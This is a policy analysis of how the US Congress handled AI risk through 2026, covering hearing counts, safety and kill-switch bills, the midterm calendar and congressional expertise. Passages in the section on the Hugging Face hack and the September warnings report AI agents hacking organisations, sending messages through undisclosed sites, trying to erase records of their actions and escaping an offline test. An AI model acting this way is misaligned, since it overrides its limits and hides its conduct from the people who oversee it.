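Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes the most useful counts of Congress's attention to AI. Its *AI Index Report 2026* counts the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI, of whom there were just 5 in 2017. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counts AI bills and mentions of AI in committee reports.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
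|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings | 18 in 2022 | 131 in 2023; 102 in 2025 |
| AI bills introduced in Congress | 171 in 2023 | 221 in 2024 |
| Mentions of AI in committee reports | about 74 in 2021–22 | 136 in 2023–24 |

The number of witnesses rose sevenfold in the year after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. No disaster had occurred, so a product that members could try for themselves seems to have had the effect of a focusing event. Two years later, attention had fallen only modestly, more slowly than one might expect from Downs's cycle. New AI products kept giving members something new to ask about.

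Few AI bills become law, but in 2024 they did no worse than other bills. Stanford HAI counted four that Congress passed that year, about 2% of the number introduced, and about 2% of all bills become law in a typical Congress. *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*, a newsletter from the legislative data vendor Legis1, reported in February 2026 that members had introduced 145 AI bills since the start of 2025 and passed one. Legis1 may define an AI bill differently from Stanford HAI, so the two counts do not show that members had lost interest.

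Counts of AI laws depend a good deal on method. The 2025 edition of Stanford's report found that the United States had passed 27 AI laws by the end of 2024, while the 2026 edition found 25 by the end of 2025, because the method had changed. Both editions note that they can miss AI provisions inside very large bills. State legislatures passed 150 AI laws in 2025, but that is an average of three per state, so the contrast with Congress is less striking than the total suggests.

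Most of this attention had little to do with catastrophe. Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses from 2017 to 2025 into twelve subjects. The largest are general AI governance (113 witnesses) and national security and defence (74). Finance and economic policy had 39, 36 of them in the House. The law firm Steptoe (2026), which tracks federal AI bills, lists proposals on robocalls, copying performers' voices and sexually explicit forgeries. The proposal on forgeries passed the Senate in January 2026. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* found six bills that explicitly addressed AI's effects on jobs in the year to March 2026.

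None of Stanford HAI's twelve subjects is catastrophic or extinction risk. A witness who warned that AI might kill everyone could appear under general governance or national security, alongside witnesses who never mentioned the idea. No one appears to have published a reliable count of how often members or witnesses have raised extinction from AI, in hearings or in the *Congressional Record*, which reports what members say on the floor. The rise in attention to AI is therefore not evidence of a similar rise in attention to extinction.

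### The Senate forums of 2023

In May 2023 AI researchers and company leaders signed an open statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, signed it too. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues began a series of nine closed meetings with executives, researchers and campaigners. They called one of the last, in December, "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". At that meeting Omaar compared fears about AI with fears about the Large Hadron Collider.

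The Senate had therefore put the extinction-risk argument on its agenda within seven months of the statement, but it did not stay there long. Schumer's group published a policy road map in May 2024. Roll Call found that the road map and its supporting material mentioned existential risk once, to record that participants in one meeting had disagreed about it. The group sent AI legislation back to the ordinary committees, where jurisdiction was already divided.

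Disagreement among the people senators consulted may explain some of this. An IBM representative told one of the meetings that AI was not an existential risk and did not need a licensing system. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed such a system in 2023. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models. Romney doubted that the proposal would pass that year, because Congress moved "as slow as molasses", particularly before an election.

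### From the China committee to the Mythos letter

The next notable warning came in June 2025, at a hearing on competition with China held by the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. A witness said the United States was in two races, one for economic and military advantage and the other towards superintelligence. He thought no country could win the second race and humanity might not survive it. He recommended a narrow dialogue with China and perhaps a treaty, if both sides could verify it, but he also wanted the United States to deregulate and speed up its own use of AI.

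The choice of committee probably helped the argument get attention, since members who would ignore a warning about superintelligence may listen to one about China. But it also made the message easier to mistake for a call to go faster. The witness used "existential" for both the challenge from China and the danger from superintelligence, so a simple word search would not distinguish the two. The select committee could investigate and make recommendations but could not send its own bills to the House floor.

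A week later, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators rarely agreed so widely about AI, but this vote was about whether states could regulate it, and they had not agreed on any federal rules.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. On 16 April, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable, a less formal meeting than a hearing, on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". According to AP, members raised the handling of government data, AI-generated pornography, energy use and whether a model might refuse to let soldiers use lethal force. Meanwhile, other members of Congress were debating surveillance, the war with Iran and funding for the Department of Homeland Security.

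Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of the think tank where Omaar works, did not think AI would kill people but still wanted serious federal funding for safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would act in time. The meeting is good evidence that some members feared a very large danger, but much weaker evidence that they knew the steps of the extinction-risk argument.

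On 13 May, 35 House members from both parties, or 8% of the chamber, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director at the White House. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, was the first to sign the letter (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). The members reported Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including every major operating system, and that more than 99% were still unpatched in April. They asked for a plan to repair such flaws, controlled access for trusted defenders, a briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45.

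Most of the seven requests concern cybersecurity, but in the sixth the members asked agencies to watch for sudden jumps in AI's ability to do AI research or to assist with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They noted that an AI able to develop its own successors could leave government and industry much less time to respond. Faster AI research is part of the first step of the extinction-risk argument, though the letter does not mention superintelligence, loss of control or extinction. John Moolenaar, who chaired the June 2025 hearing, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, both signed the letter.

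A letter is an easy way to act on a subject with divided jurisdiction because it needs no committee approval or floor time, and this one asked the executive branch to do most of the work. Members can also say more on their own than they would in a joint letter. The day after the letter appeared, the Office of Sen. Banks (2026) raised unresolved questions about whether people could keep powerful AI under control, but insisted that America must be first to build systems that improve AI better than humans can.

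### The first real incident

The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event than anything before it. It was sudden, harmed an identifiable company and suggested that worse could follow. Campaigners tried to use it at once. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated 31 July, called it a "historic inflection point" and asked for an investigation and stronger federal oversight.

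On 10 August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 18 members in asking the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. By then Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had hacked other organisations. The letter described a model breaking out of a test that was supposed to have no internet access, warned that AI could displace millions of workers, and complained that Congress had "completely failed to respond" (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

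Requesting a hearing takes less effort than any other response, and Jones and Baumgartner's theory predicts that such requests will come first. It is less clear that Congress had a remedy ready, as it did when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. It had several proposals for overseeing advanced AI but no bill whose terms the main sides had spent years negotiating. Even after the oil spill, Congress took seventeen months to pass a law, so the lack of one a month after the hack is weak evidence about whether it would eventually act.

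## What happens when warnings reach Congress just before an election?

On 8 September 2026, four weeks after Casar's letter and eight weeks before the midterm elections, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could soon kill everyone. The timing makes that autumn a test of the claim that elections draw attention away from distant dangers. If the claim is right, members facing election should have ignored the warning or dropped it for a more immediate concern, and action should have become easier after the election. One autumn cannot settle the question, because nobody can observe how the same Congress would have responded in a year without an election. But other bills that came up in the same weeks offer useful comparisons.

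### The warnings

By September the hack of Hugging Face looked worse than it had in July. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that OpenAI's models had also taken over a German wiki for two months. Six research groups had just said that the agents passed messages through at least ten other undisclosed sites. The agents also tried to erase records of their actions, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). They did this badly enough that investigators could still work out what had happened. The attempt bears more directly on the extinction-risk argument than the hacking does, because the third step of that argument is the prediction that capable systems will hide their aims from people.

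The researcher who resigned, Jacob Coxon, had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic. He gave up his Anthropic shares and wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Several of his former colleagues, including Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed (The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*).

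The signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction had already said most of what Coxon said in his warning, but he had just left one of the companies and had given up money to say it. A policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* thought that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. The adviser overlooked the 2023 Senate forums, but most House members had not attended them.

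### How members responded

These events are evidence against the strongest version of the crowding-out claim, that politicians near an election do not notice distant dangers at all. In August, after an actual hack, only 18 members had joined Casar's request for hearings. Within three days of Coxon's resignation, dozens were calling for urgent action. Solender found that most were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans.

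Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aviation. Senator Josh Hawley told Altman that a subcommittee he led was investigating the Hugging Face hack. Chuck Schumer, by then the Senate minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on AI testing, Chinese access to advanced chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Except for Hawley's investigation, these were requests and announcements, which require little of a member. The approaching election may even have encouraged some of this activity, since candidates benefit from having something to say about a subject in the news.

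Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, organised a private briefing on 16 September. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. They had an hour, and nobody from the AI companies was on the programme. Senators and House members came, but the only Republican senator was John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to HuffPost Greece's *Ο «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026), which drew on NBC News reporting. No published account appears to give the number of senators who attended, and there is no transcript because the event was a briefing, not a hearing.

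Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. Kennedy described the danger as AI improving itself until it stopped being a tool and became an independent species. Almost no Republicans attended, but this is weak evidence about their interest, since many would hesitate to attend an event Sanders organised. Hawley and Ted Cruz stayed away even though both were working on AI safety bills.

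### The bills

Congress had no shortage of proposals. The table draws mainly on Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require developers to be able to shut down the most powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown |
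| AI Emergency Button Act | Sen. John Kennedy (Republican) | Require a kill switch under the control of the company, not the government |
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Cruz–Klobuchar bill (unpublished) | Sens. Ted Cruz (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Make developers test models with government experts for catastrophic dangers, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons |
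| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sens. Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent) and Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence permanently, and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules |

Only the Sanders–Casar bill would stop anyone from building superintelligence. The others are meant to make development safer or easier to interrupt, on the assumption that it will continue. A kill switch would have been useful against the agents that hacked Hugging Face, but it would be less useful against the system in the extinction-risk argument, which would behave well until nobody could switch it off.

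### What the calendar stopped

The House returned from its summer recess on 14 September with four working days left before a six-week break for the campaign. The Kill Switch Act had been in committee since July, and four days is not enough time to take a disputed bill through committee and both chambers. Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban on 23 September, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The House had already left, so it could not vote on their bill before the election.

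Congress sets its own timetable, however. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) that some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. He could have kept the House in session if he had thought the matter urgent. The election is still partly to blame, because the recess existed to let members campaign.

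The Senate was still at work on 16 September, when Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate move a bill forward without a vote if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He said that Congress should understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay.

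The best evidence that the calendar alone can delay a bill comes from a proposed permanent ban on the sale of Chinese vehicles, which senators were trying to pass at the end of September. One of its sponsors said nearly every senator was ready to support it. Paul was again the lone holdout, this time because the bill would bar makers with more than 15% Chinese ownership, and Chinese investors held nearly 20% of Mercedes-Benz. The Senate postponed this bill until after the election too, according to Boston 25 News' *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections*. A single senator cannot defeat a popular bill, but overcoming his objection uses floor time that the majority leader may not be able to spare shortly before an election.

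Carmakers and unions backed the car ban, and the competition that worried them was both likely and near. The shortage of time therefore delayed all sorts of legislation and did not particularly hold back bills on rare catastrophes.

How Johnson used the four days is better evidence of a bias towards near and visible problems. The House had time for one AI bill, and he chose the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would shield households from rises in energy costs caused by new AI data centres. KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) called this a nod to voters' anxiety about AI. But Johnson opposed most regulation of AI safety, so he might have made the same choice in a year without an election.

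Elections can also delay a bill by giving the minority a reason to wait. Many Democrats told Solender that they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. A party that expects to write the law itself in four months has less reason to accept a weaker one now and share the credit. More working days in September would not have removed that incentive.

### What disagreement stopped

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed over how far the bill should go. Their disagreement had little to do with the election date.

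Part of the difficulty was an older dispute over state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding them if the federal standard was too weak, and wanted independent testing. The same issue made the FRONTIER Act unpopular with some Democrats and safety campaigners. On 29 September, five weeks before the election, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said they did not yet have a bipartisan agreement, so his committee could not vote on a bill until the lame duck, the session between an election and the start of the new Congress in January.

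The leaders who controlled the agenda doubted that Congress should act at all. Johnson called the fears of extinction overstated and said that companies could regulate themselves. He also argued that a moratorium on AI development, or rushed regulation, would give China the lead. This is a serious objection to the Sanders–Casar bill, but a much weaker one to a requirement to publish a safety framework, which would slow an American company very little. Johnson also said that companies should slow down if they wanted to, but a voluntary slowdown would lose the United States its lead in the same way.

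President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He had earlier spoken in favour of kill switches, so his opposition may not have extended to every bill in the table. But few Republicans had much reason to spend limited time on a bill he might veto. At the end of September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external safety audits, which gave members who disliked regulation an alternative to cite.

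Some members thought Coxon was mistaken. The senior Democrat on a congressional committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Others questioned his motives. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts suggesting that Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that fund liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Members who doubted Coxon were not always indifferent to the danger. Cruz had called AI "scary stuff" on television the same week and was negotiating a safety bill.

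No one has counted how many members considered the warning and rejected it, and many of those who called for action did not say whether they believed it. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the House kill-switch bill, responded to the alarm by writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for deliberate policymaking.

The companies publicly welcomed oversight, but they too were often divided over its form. Hindustan Times reported that some had privately warned against rules they considered too burdensome, while Anthropic tended to favour stronger regulation than the rest of the industry. Industry political groups were spending tens of millions of dollars on the elections, though they mostly backed candidates in one-sided races and their spending sometimes cancelled out.

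Congress had too little time to pass a bill in September, and disagreement had kept it from having one ready for a vote. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably impossible in the lame duck as well, and that only his own narrow proposal looked feasible soon. Passing a major law within eight weeks would have been surprising in any year, since Congress took seventeen months to pass one after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

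### What voters wanted

Polls in 2026 gave politicians little reason to think that voters opposed AI safety measures, though they might still have neglected the issue because they thought it would not win votes. In September, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% were in favour and 25% against. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. The results came out the day after Coxon resigned, so his warning probably had little effect on them. In another September poll, by AP-NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

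People can support a proposal in a survey without choosing a candidate because of it. The exit polls of 3 November come closer to measuring what influenced votes. In NBC's poll, 23% of voters called the subject "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor.

Reports of the poll differ on what "the subject" was. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, wrote that the question was about data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) both described it as a question about "AI and data centers". If the first version is right, the poll did not ask about AI safety at all, and if the second is right, it did not separate voters whose electricity bills had doubled from voters who feared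 extinction.

Other evidence from the campaign suggests that data centres, one of the few parts of the AI industry that voters can see, mattered more to them than the risk of catastrophe. The Free Press Journal reported 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in all but one. Several Democrats who won close races had campaigned on the issue.

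CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most voters in its exit poll expected AI to do more harm than good, and that those voters tended to oppose having a data centre nearby. The harm they expected could have been job losses as easily as a loss of control over AI. The subject did not dominate the election either. Voters could call several issues major factors, and the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher.

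The exit polls therefore suggest that voters did not ignore AI, but they are poor evidence that anyone won or lost a seat over catastrophic risk. A cautious politician could reasonably conclude that electricity prices were the issue that won votes.

### After the election

Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January 2027 they would hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The old Congress first returned for a lame-duck session, which offers a rough check on the calendar explanation. If bills had stalled only for lack of time, they should have started to move once the campaign was over.

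Congress found time for AI measures once its leaders agreed on a purpose and had a text. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect ratepayers from the cost of supplying data centres. After a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia drew attention to sales of AI chips to China, Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. Members had already written several chip bills, and restricting China's supply did not conflict with the aim of staying ahead of China.

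The safety bills had no such agreement behind them. AP reported on 4 December that several bills and drafts were circulating, some of them bipartisan, but with no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Members had not settled whether federal rules should override state rules. This is evidence that disagreement was the larger obstacle, but it is not conclusive, because the incoming Democratic majority had an obvious reason to wait a few more weeks.

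The election changed the bargaining over the FRONTIER Act. In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and was prepared to go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not accepted the changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The disclosure and audit requirement directly addresses the first step of the extinction-risk argument, so the bill was getting stronger on this point while losing bipartisan support.

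Members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Moran were to lead it, and more than two dozen members, about 6% of the House, had joined by the end of November. They planned to help write bills and to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to explain to Congress what had happened when an AI system failed. A caucus is an informal group that cannot send a bill to the floor or compel a company to answer questions, so its main value would be keeping some members interested between incidents.

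### The dispute over a select committee

Supporters of AI legislation also wanted a committee devoted to AI. Lieu and another House Democrat, Bill Foster, had suggested a select committee to Jeffries before Coxon resigned, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed one for the Senate. In November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado pressed both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to create one. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the post, backed a joint House-Senate committee because AI "covers so many different areas", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

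Leaders of the existing committees were less keen. Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden and Sanders, who both expected to chair committees in the new Senate, were noncommittal. Lau and colleagues reported that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. Jeffries, who was due to become Speaker, had declined in October to rule it out. Schumer had not said where he stood when he defeated Van Hollen on 1 December.

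The committee leaders had an interest in the outcome, but their argument was reasonable. Several were already drafting AI bills, and a new panel would need months to hire staff and hold hearings. If, like the select committee on China, it lacked the power to send bills to the floor, it would add more hearings without making a law easier to pass. Hickenlooper could answer that the Senate had left AI to the ordinary committees after the 2023 forums, and that those committees had produced very little.

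Support for a select committee does not show that a member took the warnings seriously. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong also favoured one, because it "would be a waste" for the member's own staff to spend time learning about AI when a select committee could do the work.

A safety law in the new Congress will need Republican votes, whichever committee writes it. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, at least four Republican senators must join them to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto would take about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Cruz said in November that he hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in 2027.

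## How much technical expertise does Congress have, and does it change decisions?

A committee drafting an AI safety law needs people who can judge what AI companies tell it, and few members of Congress can do that themselves. The American system leaves Congress to write the laws, whereas civil servants in parliamentary systems develop more of the policy, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

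Some people think Congress neglects unlikely catastrophes because it lacks the expertise to understand them. Others think members could learn what they need to know but gain little by doing so. Hiring scientists would help if Congress lacks expertise, but it might change nothing if members have no reason to listen to them.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early notice of the benefits and harms of new technology, and closed it in 1995. OTA was a support agency, a non-partisan body that does research for Congress.

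Members of Congress wanted the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because the executive branch employed most of the government's experts. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often took advice on a research programme from "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Congress has a similar problem with AI, since many leading experts work for companies it might regulate.

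An OTA study went through five stages.

1. A committee chair asked for it, sometimes on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. OTA's board could also start a study, and so could its director after consulting the board. An ordinary member could not.
2. The board oversaw the office. It had six senators and six House members, half from each party, so neither party could outvote the other.
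3. OTA's analysts did the research with contractors and a panel of outside advisers.
4. Other experts reviewed the draft.
5. The final report set out Congress's options, with the arguments for and against each, but did not recommend one.

The last stage distinguished OTA from the National Academies, the main scientific advisers outside government. The Academies usually try to agree on a recommendation. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought many members preferred OTA's approach because they did not want anyone to tell them what to do.

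OTA produced about 750 assessments and shorter papers. Its budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, or $33.4 million in 2019 dollars. Congress capped its staff at 143 from fiscal 1985, and contractors did much of the remaining work. The reported staff total rose to 210 in fiscal 1993, possibly because OTA had begun counting contractors.

Congressional staff seem to have valued OTA. In a 1990 survey, half of respondents called it "very" useful and none called it "not useful", according to *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, a New Republic opinion piece in favour of reviving the office. But staff may have found OTA's reports useful without changing bills because of them.

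### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won the House in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they began with Congress itself. Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do its work. Amo Houghton, another Republican, proposed moving a smaller version of OTA into the Congressional Research Service, cutting its jobs from 190 to 140 and its budget from $22 million to $15 million. Congress closed OTA without keeping even the smaller version.

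The Senate Appropriations Committee doubted that the Congressional Research Service could take on OTA's work without harming its own work. Senator Daniel Inouye pointed out that the remaining support agencies were likely to have less money, more duties, or both. His warning was reasonable, since an agency that could in principle study a subject may have nobody free to do it.

OTA's critics also called it slow. Its reports could take eighteen months or more, and some appeared after Congress had decided. Such delays matter more for AI, which changes faster, than for a danger like asteroids, which changes little from one decade to the next. An eighteen-month study that began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 would appear in March 2028.

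The complaint of bias was more damaging. In the 1980s OTA questioned whether the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles, would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls in 1984 but accused some of its staff of setting out to discredit the project. Senator Jesse Helms later called OTA's work on the project "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a former Democratic congressman, replied in 2016 that OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed.

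Even if OTA was right about missile defence, its findings could have lost it Republican support. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, so Republicans had less say in what committees asked it to study. A balanced board and outside review did not protect OTA once one party had concluded that its experts were opponents. An agency that told Congress whether advanced AI was likely to cause a catastrophe would face the same danger.

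### What Congress has instead

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), took over part of OTA's role. It began with a trial study of biometric border checks in 2002 and had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020, or slightly less than one a year. OTA had produced more than thirty items a year, counting short papers as well as full assessments.

In 2019 GAO set up a larger science and technology team, which it planned to expand from 49 people to 70 that year and eventually to between 100 and 140. The upper figure is close to OTA's staff limit, but GAO's team also audits federal science programmes and writes engineering guides, so only part of the team does what OTA did.

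The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and analyses policy, usually much faster than OTA did, but it has a backlog even in its routine work. In 2026 its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that the service had tested six AI models on summarising about 1,000 bills. Fewer than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. She asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and AI developers, who would help the service use AI rather than advise Congress on its dangers.

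Outside organisations also lend experts to Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. These fellows typically stay for about a year, so an office that relies on one may soon have to find a replacement.

Congress has fewer staff on its committees, where policy expertise matters most. A 2019 review of Congress's scientific advice by the National Academy of Public Administration found that committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. Much of that cut came in 1995, when the new House majority reduced staff across all committees. The number of hearings fell by 63% between the Congress that began in 1979 and the one that began in 2015. Headcounts do not measure knowledge, and researchers can do more with the internet than without it, but the remaining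 staff also have more subjects to cover.

House members have each been limited to 18 permanent staff in their personal offices since 1975. The average district had about 500,000 people then and has more than 760,000 today, and email has made it easier for constituents to write. The academy found that answering them left fewer staff for policy work. Low pay also makes it harder to recruit specialists. In 2022 the House set a minimum staff salary of $45,000, a small fraction of what an AI company pays an experienced researcher.

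In a 2016 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, senior staff reported that members lacked the time and resources to understand and consider legislation. Staff have an interest in calling for more staff, but the academy's counts support their account. The academy concluded that nearly every indicator of Congress's capacity was getting worse.

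The academy did not consider whether to revive OTA, because Congress had been assigning technology assessment to GAO for nearly two decades. It recommended strengthening both GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office under a congressional science adviser. The Congressional Research Service had commissioned the review at Congress's instruction, so the service had a stake in the findings.

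### The attempts to bring OTA back

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by appointing a board and funding it. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, but the final spending law left the money out. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced bills to revive OTA in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

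Takano tried again to revive the congressional technology office on 29 October 2026, with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes several changes made in response to the old complaints.

| Complaint about OTA | What the 2026 bill would do |
|---|---|
| Its reports came too late | Make the office answer requests for technical help within 14 days |
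| It served only a few powerful members | Let any member ask for technical help without the board's approval |
| It favoured one party | Balance full studies between the parties' requests as far as practicable, and publish the totals each year |
| It duplicated other agencies | Make it coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service |

FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* reported that the bill did not specify any funding and that Congress had only about two months left to pass it. Separately, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology proposed the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill for an office of the congressional science and technology adviser, which the academy had recommended seven years earlier.

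Two of Takano's co-sponsors are among the members who least need such an office. Bill Foster is a physicist, and Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. They may see the need more clearly because they know how much their colleagues miss. Most members notice their lack of technical knowledge only when it embarrasses them, as it did when senators questioned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in 2018, an episode that the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* mentions.

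Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since $6 million is less than a millionth of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends each year. Congress has repeatedly chosen not to spend the money, which suggests that it lacks expertise partly because of what its members want.

### Whom committees ask for advice

Hearings show which outsiders committees choose to consult. *How Are Politicians Informed* (Ban, Park and You) covers 74,082 committee hearings held between 1960 and 2018 and the 755,540 witnesses who appeared at them. Federal officials made up 25% of the witnesses. Think tanks and universities supplied 8.5%, slightly fewer than corporations. The number of witnesses peaked in the late 1970s and has since fallen to about a fifth of that level.

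Ban and colleagues also measured how analytical the testimony was by calculating the share of each witness's words in House transcripts that were associated with reasoning and evidence. Federal officials and researchers had the highest shares, and private citizens and religious representatives had the lowest. The difference was modest. An average witness spoke 1,923 words, and an official used about 32 more analytical words than a citizen. Word counts also can't show whether a claim is true, since a mistaken analysis uses much the same vocabulary as a sound one.

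Committees called more researchers and officials when they were exploring a subject than when they were considering a particular bill. For bills, they turned more to trade unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues infer that committees want to learn about a subject first and then find out who would support or oppose a law. If so, scientists are most likely to be useful before members commit to a bill.

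Party interests also affected which witnesses committees chose. When the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, the share of federal officials among witnesses was 2.6 percentage points lower, and the share from think tanks and universities was 2 points higher. The drop in officials occurred on subjects the president had emphasised in his State of the Union speeches. Committees therefore heard less from some of the most analytical witnesses because those witnesses worked for a political opponent.

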